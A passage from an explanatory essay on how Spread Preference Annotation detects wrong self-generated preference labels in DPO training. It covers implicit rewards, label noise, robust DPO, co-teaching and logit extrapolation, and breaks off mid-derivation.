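# Finding a weaker model's wrong preference labels with a more strongly aligned model

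## How a model comes to label its own training data

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers to instructions, and then train it on preferences. Each preference example contains a prompt, two responses and a label naming the better response, and training shifts probability towards that response. Preference labels from people are expensive, so several research groups have had the model label its own data in rounds. In each round, the model produces two answers to a prompt, a score computed from its own probabilities determines which answer is labelled better, and the next round trains the model on that label.

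Some of these labels are wrong. In *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA), Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed finding them by imitating a more strongly aligned version of the model and distrusting the labels that this version supports least. SPA assumes that such a version predicts preferences better than the model itself, which is not as obvious as it may seem.

Kim and colleagues print answers to the prompt "Who is Larry Page?" from differently trained versions of one model. The version without any preference training answers in three sentences and correctly says that Page graduated from the University of Michigan. The version trained with SPA writes four paragraphs and wrongly says that he earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford and was a Time Person of the Year. If a single model had sampled both answers and scored the long one higher, its label would be wrong for a reader who wants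 a true biography. Nobody would check the label before the pair went into the training set, and the next round would make answers like the long one more probable.

### From preference pairs to an implicit reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label saying which response is better. Write $y_w$ for the response labelled better and $y_l$ for the other. To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons that also underlies chess ratings. It gives each response a hidden score $r$, the reward, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

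$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. It also charges the model for drifting away from a fixed earlier version, the reference model:

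$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the trained model's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the reference model's. The smaller $\beta$ is, the less training penalizes that movement.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known exact solution:

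$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and Bradley-Terry needs nothing except that difference. What remains, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward. The implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$ is the margin, $m$, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model to make margins large by minimising this loss:

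$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the change in log-probability, from the reference model to the trained one, of the response labelled better, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the other response. The average is taken over all pairs in the training set.

Some invented numbers for the two Larry Page answers, with $\beta = 0.1$, the value SPA uses:

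| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −120 | −110 | +10 | 1.0 |
| Short | −80 | −76 | +4 | 0.4 |

If the long answer is labeled as better, the margin is 0.6 and the model gives that label a probability of $\sigma(0.6)$, about 65%. If the short answer is labeled as better, the margin is −0.6 and the probability is about 35%. The model favors the long answer because training has raised its probability more, even though the short answer is still far more probable in absolute terms, as short texts nearly always are.

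Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so training pushes hardest where the label contradicts the model's current ranking. In the example, a label that prefers the short answer gets a weight of 0.65, and one that prefers the long answer gets 0.35. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but if the model ranked a pair correctly and the label is wrong, it pushes the model harder toward the mistake.

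### How SPA produces its labels

Kim and colleagues start with an initial model, a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Their seed data is 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4 wrote the seed labels, although the paper describes them as human-annotated. SPA therefore spreads GPT-4's preferences. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback by collecting responses from a pool of 17 models and having GPT-4 score them. In a check on 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with a single human annotator 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would have given 33%. The annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 could stand in for one of them about as well as another annotator could.

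The loop then runs as follows:

1. DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs turns the initial model into a first, weakly aligned model.
2. That model answers 8,000 new prompts, twice each, with some randomness in the sampling (a temperature of 0.7) and at most 300 tokens per answer.
3. For each answer, SPA computes the implicit reward under the model that wrote it, relative to the initial model. The answer with the higher reward gets the label "better".
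4. One pass of training on these pairs produces the next model, which then answers and labels 20,000 further prompts. Its successor does the same with 30,000.

By the end the model has trained on 58,000 pairs that earlier versions of itself labelled, 29 for every seed pair.

Step 3 records only whether the probability of one answer beating the other exceeds 50%, so a pair at 51% and a pair at 99% enter the training set with identical labels. After this step, SPA's detector softens the labels it flags as doubtful.

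The reference model also changes between labelling and training. For labelling, SPA scores every response against the initial model, so the score reflects everything the model has learned from the seed data onward. For training, SPA starts from the previous round's model and also uses it as the reference. The model being trained is therefore identical to its reference at the first step of each round, so every margin is zero and every label has a probability of exactly 50%, however confident the labeller was.

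The choice of reference for labelling seems to matter. Kim and colleagues compared three options in the second round, with the detector switched off. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. After a correction for answer length, the win rate was 15.1% with labels measured against the initial model, 13.7% with labels measured against the previous round's model, and 12.8% with labels from raw probabilities, which use no reference. These win rates test the labels only indirectly, through the model trained on them, so a labelling rule could score well and still get many individual pairs wrong.

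### Why the labels go wrong

Kim and colleagues give two reasons to expect wrong labels: the new data may differ from the data the labeller learned from, and the labeller may have learned the reward poorly.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models, which are language models with an added layer that outputs a score. The explicit model did better in only 52% of experiments on held-out data from the training source, but in more than 90% on data from other sources. Changing only the prompts or only the responses was enough to make the implicit reward do worse than the explicit model. In SPA, the responses are probably a bigger problem than the prompts, since every round draws its prompts from the same UltraFeedback pool as the seed data. The seed responses come from a mix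 of other models, but from the first round on the labeller has to rank responses from a single model that keeps changing.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of a response, which tends to capture meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's particular tokens, and they show that raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. They trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards ranked 64.6% of held-out pairs correctly, and 60.2% after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses. The explicit models ranked 75.2% and 66.5% correctly. But on mathematics and code, which were far from the training data, the implicit rewards did better, with 72.0% against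 62.1%.

Some evidence also suggests that implicit rewards are relatively good at the narrower task of ranking a model's own answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method much like SPA at about the same time. On 500 pairs of self-generated answers, their implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, against 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. The choice of pairs probably favors the implicit reward. They came from a dataset built by taking the answers it ranked best and worst out of 16 (with a correction for length), so they were pairs to which it gave clearly different scores.

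Even so, about 30% of the labels differed from GPT-4o's. Not all of those are errors, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes. But the rate could well be higher for SPA, whose first labeller was trained on 2,000 pairs, while the labeller in that test was trained on all 60,000 or so in UltraFeedback. SPA also samples two answers at random instead of picking the extremes from 16, which should make the answers harder to tell apart. At a 30% rate, about 2,400 of the 8,000 labels in SPA's first round would be disputed.

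The mistakes also do not look random. Before Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the answers their implicit reward labelled as better were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it labelled as worse. SPA's answers also grew longer, from about 900 characters for the initial model to about 2,750 after two rounds. Each round trains on labels from the previous one, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors from noisy labels can accumulate.

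### What "stronger" means

The idea of checking a weaker model's labels with a stronger one sounds safe partly because "stronger" can mean several things.

In SPA, a more strongly aligned model is one optimised further towards the same reward. Kim and colleagues define the imitated model in a footnote as equivalent to one trained with a KL term $(1+\lambda)$ times smaller, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that they choose. This definition doesn't address whether the model's preferences are correct. In the exact solution given earlier, a smaller $\beta$ widens the gap in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between any two responses by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. If the reward is higher for the long Larry Page answer, the more strongly aligned model prefers that answer with more confidence. Real models only approximate that solution, so their rankings can change and become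 either more or less accurate.

Accuracy about preferences is a different, measurable property. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of unseen pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward, with ties counting half. A model might become more accurate through more labels, cleaner labels or a different way of computing the reward, without weakening the pull towards the reference model.

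"Stronger" can also have its everyday meaning of larger or more capable. Cui and colleagues have this meaning in mind when they list, among the advantages of AI feedback, that its quality improves as the annotating models become more capable. SPA doesn't use such a model, since its detector is the same size as the labeller and descends from it. Size alone also doesn't determine accuracy. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1 model with eight billion parameters ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. An explicit reward model built on Llama-3.1 at the same size ranked 68.0% correctly.

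With these senses apart, the assumption behind SPA becomes a chain of three premises:

1. A model optimised further towards the same reward predicts preferences better than the model that wrote the labels.
2. Better predictions expose wrong labels: the detector gives low probability to labels that are wrong, and mostly to those.
3. Some treatment of the exposed labels, such as softening them, dropping the pairs or flipping the labels, makes the next model better than it would otherwise have been.

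Premise 1 is that a model optimised further is more accurate. The definitions don't imply this, so it needs evidence. Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 is true, because a detector can be right more often overall and still agree with the labeller on the pairs the labeller got wrong. This is a real concern when both models' training started from the same 2,000 pairs, since they may share a bias towards long answers. Premise 3 could be true for reasons unrelated to the other two, because softening a tenth of the labels might help a little even if they were picked at random. So the higher benchmark scores that Kim and colleagues report when using the detector don't by themselves show that it found the wrong labels.

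## What makes a preference label wrong

SPA's detector should give wrong labels a low probability. Checking this requires a standard for calling a label wrong, but preference data usually come without correct answers to compare the labels against.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, start by naming a target preference, such as a preference for the more helpful answer. Anything else that influences the labels, such as a taste for long answers, then counts as bias. With one source of bias, the labels in a dataset are a mixture:

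$$p^{\text{obs}} = (1-\epsilon)\,p^{*} + \epsilon\,p^{\text{bias}}$$

Here $p^{*}$ is the probability that a judgment by the target standard favors a given response over the other, $p^{\text{bias}}$ is the same probability under the bias, and $\epsilon$ is the share of labels that follow the bias. If the target is the preferences of a group of people, $p^{*}$ is the share of the group that prefers the response. A label is noisy if it marks a response as better when that response's $p^{*}$ is below 50%.

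The same label can be right for one target and wrong for another. SPA's target is in effect GPT-4's preferences. If GPT-4 preferred the long Larry Page answer, a label favoring that answer would be correct for SPA's target but wrong for a reader who wants a true biography.

### Four pairs

If the target is that reader's standard, a label favoring the long answer is clearly a mistake because the answer names the wrong university, and flipping the label fixes it.

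Two accurate biographies of Page may differ only in wording. If one's reward is 0.1 points higher, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. Nearly half of all honest labels will then favor the slightly worse text, and correcting them gains almost nothing because the two texts are nearly tied. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models this kind of uncertainty separately from mislabelling. Mislabelling flips a correct label, whereas an uncertain pair's label is drawn at random, with odds that depend on the difference in reward.

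A third pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response weighs the factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. If half the target group wants the long answer and half wants the short one, $p^{*}$ is 50% under the definition, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Flipping the label would only replace one half's preference with the other's.

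In one example from Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a user asks which dog breed is the smallest. In one response the assistant says it doesn't really know, and in the other it asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind. Neither response names a breed. One may be slightly more helpful, so the label could be correct, but the pair teaches a model very little about good answers. Dropping the pair seems more sensible than correcting its label.

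Of these four labels, only the one on the Larry Page pair is clearly an error to correct. But a detector that outputs a single probability may give any of them a low score. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) make a similar point about margins in *Learning Where It Matters*. A pair with a low margin may be a hard example worth learning from, or it may have a bad label.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *ROPO* how easy it is to confuse near ties with wrong labels. Suppose the target favors the better response 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped at random. A model that fits these labels perfectly gives the better response a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. A correct label therefore gets 54%, and a wrong label on a similar pair gets 46%. If the model is still off by four points on each pair, which is likely in the middle of training, both labels can get 50%. Wrong labels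 are easiest to detect where the target strongly favors one response. If it favors one 95% of the time, the figures are 68% and 32%, and the model can be off by up to 18 points before both labels get the same probability.

Ordinary reward models often confidently favor one response in a pair on which annotators strongly disagree, so a label favoring the other response can look just as doubtful as a plain mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small gap between the two responses' rewards identifies these contested pairs. For ordinary reward models, the chance that a contested pair had a smaller gap than a pair on which annotators agreed was between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing.

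### Random flips and robust DPO

The simplest account of noise is that every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being flipped, whatever the pair contains. In this case a developer doesn't need a detector at all. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$. Swapping the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the opposite label is $\ell(-m)$. The robust loss is

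$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}, \qquad 0 \le \epsilon < \tfrac12$$

To see why it works, let $m$ be the margin under the correct label. The training set contains that label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the flipped one with probability $\epsilon$, so the expected loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) + \epsilon\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2}{1-2\epsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

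The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2$ equals $1-2\epsilon$. On average, the noisy labels give exactly the loss that clean labels would have given.

This doesn't identify a single wrong label. In fact the robust loss makes each wrong label do more damage. It adds $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ to the weight of every pair in the gradient, whether its label is right or wrong. Consider many pairs like the Larry Page one, where the short answer is better but the model favors the long one by a margin of 0.6, and let 20% of the labels be wrong:

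| | Share of labels | Weight, DPO | Weight, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label (short answer) | 80% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Wrong label (long answer) | 20% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Net push towards the short answer | | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The wrong labels push almost twice as hard as before, but the correct ones outnumber them four to one. The net push is 0.65, the same as DPO would produce if every label were correct.

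Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or about 2.8 times as many when the flip rate $\epsilon$ is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%. In one of their experiments, a small model (GPT-2 large) learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels.

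Developers also have to know or tune the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss that has the right optimum even if the developer overestimates the rate. But they too assume a single rate for the whole dataset.

### When errors follow a pattern

That assumption can fail. Suppose a labeller always prefers the longer response, and the longer response is better in 800 pairs out of 1,000. The overall error rate is 20%, as in the table, but the labeller is wrong on all 200 pairs where the shorter response is better. Robust DPO, given the correct error rate, still raises the weight of a wrong label from 0.35 to 0.69 in a pair like the Larry Page one, and now there are no correct labels on similar pairs to counteract it.

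Collecting more labels won't remove a consistent bias either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent errors around a stable preference tend to average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. They are concerned that stressful working conditions might shift human raters' judgments, but this is still a hypothesis.

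A model that labels its own data will almost certainly make errors that follow a pattern. SPA computes each label from the model's probabilities, so the same model always gives the same pair the same label. Whatever makes the model rank one pair wrongly, such as the length of a response, will probably make it rank similar pairs wrongly too.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, measured how patterned errors affect robust DPO. They flipped labels in UltraFeedback with a probability that depended on features of the pair, trained a one-billion-parameter model, and tested how well it ranked clean pairs. Without added flips, robust DPO ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, against 68.2% for ordinary DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, it was still three points ahead, at 61.7%. With 40% flipped, it fell to 47.7%, below chance and below ordinary DPO's 51.9%.

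Xu and colleagues' own method estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of its responses, and it stayed at 70.8%. This shows that patterned noise can be corrected if one knows roughly what the pattern depends on. The test favored the method, though, because the simulated flips came from the same kind of formula that the method fits. Real errors may depend on things nobody has thought to measure.

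The choice of target can also change whether a correction seems to have worked. Afzali and colleagues added length-biased labels to UltraFeedback at a rate of 30% and compared several training methods. Robust DPO produced the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens against 407 for ordinary DPO. If the target excludes length, Robust DPO made the problem worse. But GPT-4 preferred its answers to the starting model's 57% of the time, the highest rate of any method. We can't tell from the win rate alone whether the answers were better or GPT-4 is also biased towards length.

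### What human labels look like

Human preference data contain all of these cases. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic-HH with the rankings of eight high-scoring reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label on 7.1% of the pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%. Im and Li cite this work for the concern that such datasets contain more than 25% noise, but low agreement with a committee of models doesn't necessarily mean a label is wrong.

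Yeh and colleagues' follow-up makes the difference clear. Three annotators judged 160 of the pairs again, this time with the options "both are good" and "both are bad", and explained their choices. The researchers then sorted the causes of trouble in three kinds of unreliable pair:

| Cause | No model agrees with the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
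| Subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The column for pairs where no model agrees with the label covers only labels that most of the new annotators also rejected. Even there, only 64% of the cases were plain mislabelling. If that rate holds for the whole group, its plain mistakes make up less than 5% of the dataset. The other groups surely contain some too, but mislabelling explained almost none of the cases where annotators disagreed. Yeh and colleagues therefore cleaned the data by flipping the labels that all eight models rejected, removing the group in which pairs of harmful or useless responses were most common, and keeping the pairs that seemed to be matters of taste.

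The amount of "noise" found depends on the detector. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on several preference datasets. It flagged 39% of the labelled responses in Anthropic-HH but only 6% in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4's labels may be better, or they may just be more consistent, since a labeller that makes the same mistake every time leaves few contradictions for such a tool to find.

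Zhang and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. In a sample of these disagreements, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise separates random variation between annotators from systematic variation, which a model could learn.

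### Whose preference counts as noise

A serious objection to cleaning labels with a stronger model is that it could erase minority preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the long necklace answer and 30% prefer the short one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes tend to score one answer in such pairs much higher than the other. A detector built on such a model would flag the minority's labels, and flipping them would produce a dataset in which everyone appears to want long answers. A more strongly aligned model in SPA's sense could make this worse, because it ranks answers in much the same way but with more confidence.

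The best reply is that a stated target at least makes the choice visible. Without one, "noise" may mean whatever the stronger model disagrees with. If the target is what most annotators prefer, the labels from the 30% are noise by definition, and anyone can object to that definition. If the target is what each user prefers, those labels are correct and the detector is wrong to flag them. Researchers can then collect labels from the people concerned and count how many flagged labels match their preferences.

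Stating a target doesn't protect a minority that the target leaves out or identify which pairs are contested, and asking several people about every pair is expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict both the average of annotators' judgments of a response and how much those judgments vary. On MultiPref, it ranked pairs about as accurately as an ordinary reward model, and the score for telling contested pairs from agreed ones rose from 46% to 62%. The new score is better than chance, but a developer relying on the model would still mistake many differences of taste for errors.

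## How SPA imitates a stronger model to find doubtful labels

SPA detects doubtful labels using only the probabilities of two models, the one in training and its reference model, rather than several people's judgments of each pair. DPO already computes these probabilities. Kim and colleagues describe two versions of the detector. The simpler one flags the labels in which the model in training has the least confidence. The full version, which they recommend, instead uses the confidence of an imitated, more strongly aligned model.

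### Flagging and softening

In the simpler version, each training step handles a batch of 32 pairs:

1. The model in training computes the margin $m$ of every pair, with the previous round's model as the reference. The probability $\sigma(m)$ is its confidence in the label.
2. SPA flags a label if this confidence is below a threshold $\tau$, set so that about 10% of labels fall below it.
3. Labels without a flag go into the ordinary DPO loss, and flagged labels go into a softened one.
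4. One update changes the model's weights, and the next batch follows.

Ideally the threshold would be the 10th percentile of confidence across all the round's pairs. But the model changes at every step, so a confidence of 48% can be low at one point in the round and ordinary at another. SPA therefore sets the threshold from the 50 most recent pairs. This estimate is noisy, since the fifth-lowest of 50 random pairs can easily be at the 6th or the 14th percentile of the data. Whether SPA flags a borderline label depends partly on which pairs happened to come just before it. SPA also flags about 10% of labels whether 2% or 40% of all labels are wrong.

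For a flagged pair, the softened loss mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}(m) = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(m) + \alpha\,\ell(-m), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Here $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss, as before. The training target for the pair becomes a 90% chance that the labelled response is better, instead of 100%. In the gradient, the weight of the pair falls from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m) - \alpha$:

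| Margin | Weight, ordinary label | Weight, softened label |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

This treatment is mild. It weakens the push toward the label by a fifth at a margin of zero, and by less at negative margins. The push reverses only when the model already gives the label a probability above 90%, which corresponds to a margin above about 2.2.

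If SPA flags the label on the Larry Page pair, which wrongly favors the long answer, the target is still a 90% chance that the long answer is better. Training on the pair therefore still makes answers like the long one more probable. Dropping the pair would remove this effect, and flipping the label would reverse it. A 90% target would be about right if one in ten flagged labels were wrong, but the share is probably higher because SPA flags the most doubtful labels.

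Softening subtracts a constant from the weights of only the pairs the detector picks out, so its usefulness depends on the detector. Robust DPO makes the opposite correction by adding a constant to the weight of every pair.

### Co-teaching and the idea of a second opinion

The idea that low confidence suggests a wrong label comes from image classification, where researchers usually refer to a large loss instead. In DPO, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, so the least confident 10% of labels are also the 10% with the largest loss.

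*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) builds on the observation that neural networks learn clean, easy patterns before they memorize wrong labels. Early in training, an image with a large loss is therefore more likely to have a wrong label. Preference data seems to behave similarly. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that noisy preference pairs are hard for reward models to fit and cause sharp fluctuations during training.

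But a network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps an image with a wrong label, training on that image lowers its loss there, which makes it more likely to keep the image next time. Han and colleagues therefore train two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. In each batch, each network picks the images on which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains on those. The two networks should make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the errors that the other would have kept.

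The exchange helped most when the wrong labels followed a pattern. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the researchers changed 45% of the labels in each class to one particular other class. Co-teaching then classified 72.6% of test images correctly, compared with 58.1% for a method in which a single network selects its own data and 49.5% for ordinary training. When the researchers instead changed 50% of the labels to other classes at random, co-teaching scored 74.0% and the single network 71.1%.

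*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) also trains two networks. Each network fits two overlapping bell curves to its losses and uses them to split the training images into those with probably clean labels and those with probably noisy ones. The other network then trains on this split, discarding the noisy group's labels and replacing them with guesses that average both networks' predictions. Training on labelled and unlabelled examples together is called semi-supervised learning, and *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied it to DPO.

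Li and colleagues also measured how much the second network helps. They compared a network trained alone, which divided the data by its own losses, with one network from a jointly trained pair. The network from the pair was better in every test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only by 0.2 to 2.2 points, with the largest gains at the highest noise levels. The second network helped much less than in the most favorable test of co-teaching, perhaps because the rest of the method already dealt with many of the wrong labels.

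Kim and colleagues cite both works as the source of what they call de-coupled noise detection. They have a similar worry about their simpler version. The model in training starts each round as an exact copy of the labeller, so its confidence may not be much help in finding the labeller's mistakes. They don't train a second network, which for a language model with seven billion parameters would be expensive. Instead, they calculate a second opinion from the two models they already have:

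$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

The logits $h$ are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The formula moves the current model's logits $h_\theta$ further away from the reference model's logits $h_{\text{ref}}$, which gives $\tilde h$. SPA then computes the confidence in each label from $\tilde h$ instead of $h_\theta$, and flags the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence, as before. The training loss still uses the current model's margin.

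Suppose the next word in a biography of Page is either "Michigan" or "Stanford", and the reference model gives each 50%. The model in training gives "Stanford" 60%. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the extrapolated model gives "Stanford" about 65%.

This is much weaker de-coupling than in the earlier work. Li and colleagues name four things that keep their networks different: the random starting weights, the division of the data, the order of the batches and the training targets. None of these differ in SPA. The imitated model has no weights of its own and is extrapolated entirely from the model in training and the model that produced the labels. It can find mistakes that the model in training would miss only if the extrapolation makes their judgments differ.

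### Why extrapolation imitates a stronger model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) justify this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They wanted to save developers from retraining a model to try each new strength $\beta$ of the pull towards the reference model. They proved that, in the ideal case, one aligned model is enough to calculate the models for all other values of $\beta$.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the exact solution for strength $\beta$. Rearranging that solution gives

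$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = Z(x)\,\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Now make the pull weaker by a factor of $1+\lambda$. In the exact solution, $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $e^{(1+\lambda)r/\beta}$, which is the same quantity raised to the power $1+\lambda$. Substituting the right-hand side above gives

$$\pi_{\beta/(1+\lambda)}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{1+\lambda} = \frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_\beta(y \mid x)^{1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{-\lambda}$$

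The factor $C(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so we don't need to know it. Every model in the family is a geometric mixture of the aligned and reference models, meaning a weighted average of their log-probabilities, with weights $1+\lambda$ and $-\lambda$ respectively. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the reference model, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the aligned model. Values in between interpolate between the two, and positive values extrapolate beyond the aligned model.

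The two papers define $\lambda$ differently. The $\lambda$ of Liu and colleagues equals $1+\lambda$ in SPA's notation, so their $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, and SPA's $\lambda = 1/2$ corresponds to their $\lambda = 1.5$.

In SPA, the model in training is partway through a round and hasn't reached the optimum for any reward fixed in advance. But any model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. The extrapolated model therefore imitates one that has been optimized further for the current model's implicit reward, whether or not that reward is accurate.

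A bigger difficulty is that $C(x)$ sums over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the mixture to one token at a time, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary. They show that this is the same as combining the logits and applying a softmax, which gives SPA's formula. The token-by-token version only approximates the mixture of whole responses.

They checked the approximation on summarising Reddit posts, by comparing extrapolated models with models retrained at weaker strengths. When another language model judged the summaries, the two sets of models did about equally well, even when the strength was ten times weaker. They also measured how often a model gave the better of two existing summaries the higher average log-probability per token, and on this test the gap between extrapolated and retrained models grew as the extrapolation became stronger.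 The second test is closer to what SPA needs, because SPA uses the extrapolated model only to rank existing answers, not to write new ones. But the match isn't exact, since SPA ranks answers by the change in their log-probability since the previous round.

SPA's extrapolation is also milder than any in that test, where the weakest was 2 on Liu and colleagues' scale. Mild extrapolation seems fairly safe in other settings. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to imitate extrapolated models of different strengths. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained at 1.5 solved 41.3%, compared with 37.5% for the original aligned model and 29.6% for the model trained at 10. On a larger set of mathematics problems, 1.5 made no difference. These results measure problem solving, and a model can get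 better at that without getting better at comparing two answers.

### What extrapolation changes

SPA flags a fixed share of labels, so extrapolation matters only if it changes the order of the pairs. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues work out when this happens, but it can be derived from their formulas, as shown below.

Suppose first that SPA could use the exact mixture of whole responses. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\tilde\pi$ for the extrapolated one. Taking logarithms of the mixture gives

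$$\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = (1+\lambda)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log C(x)$$

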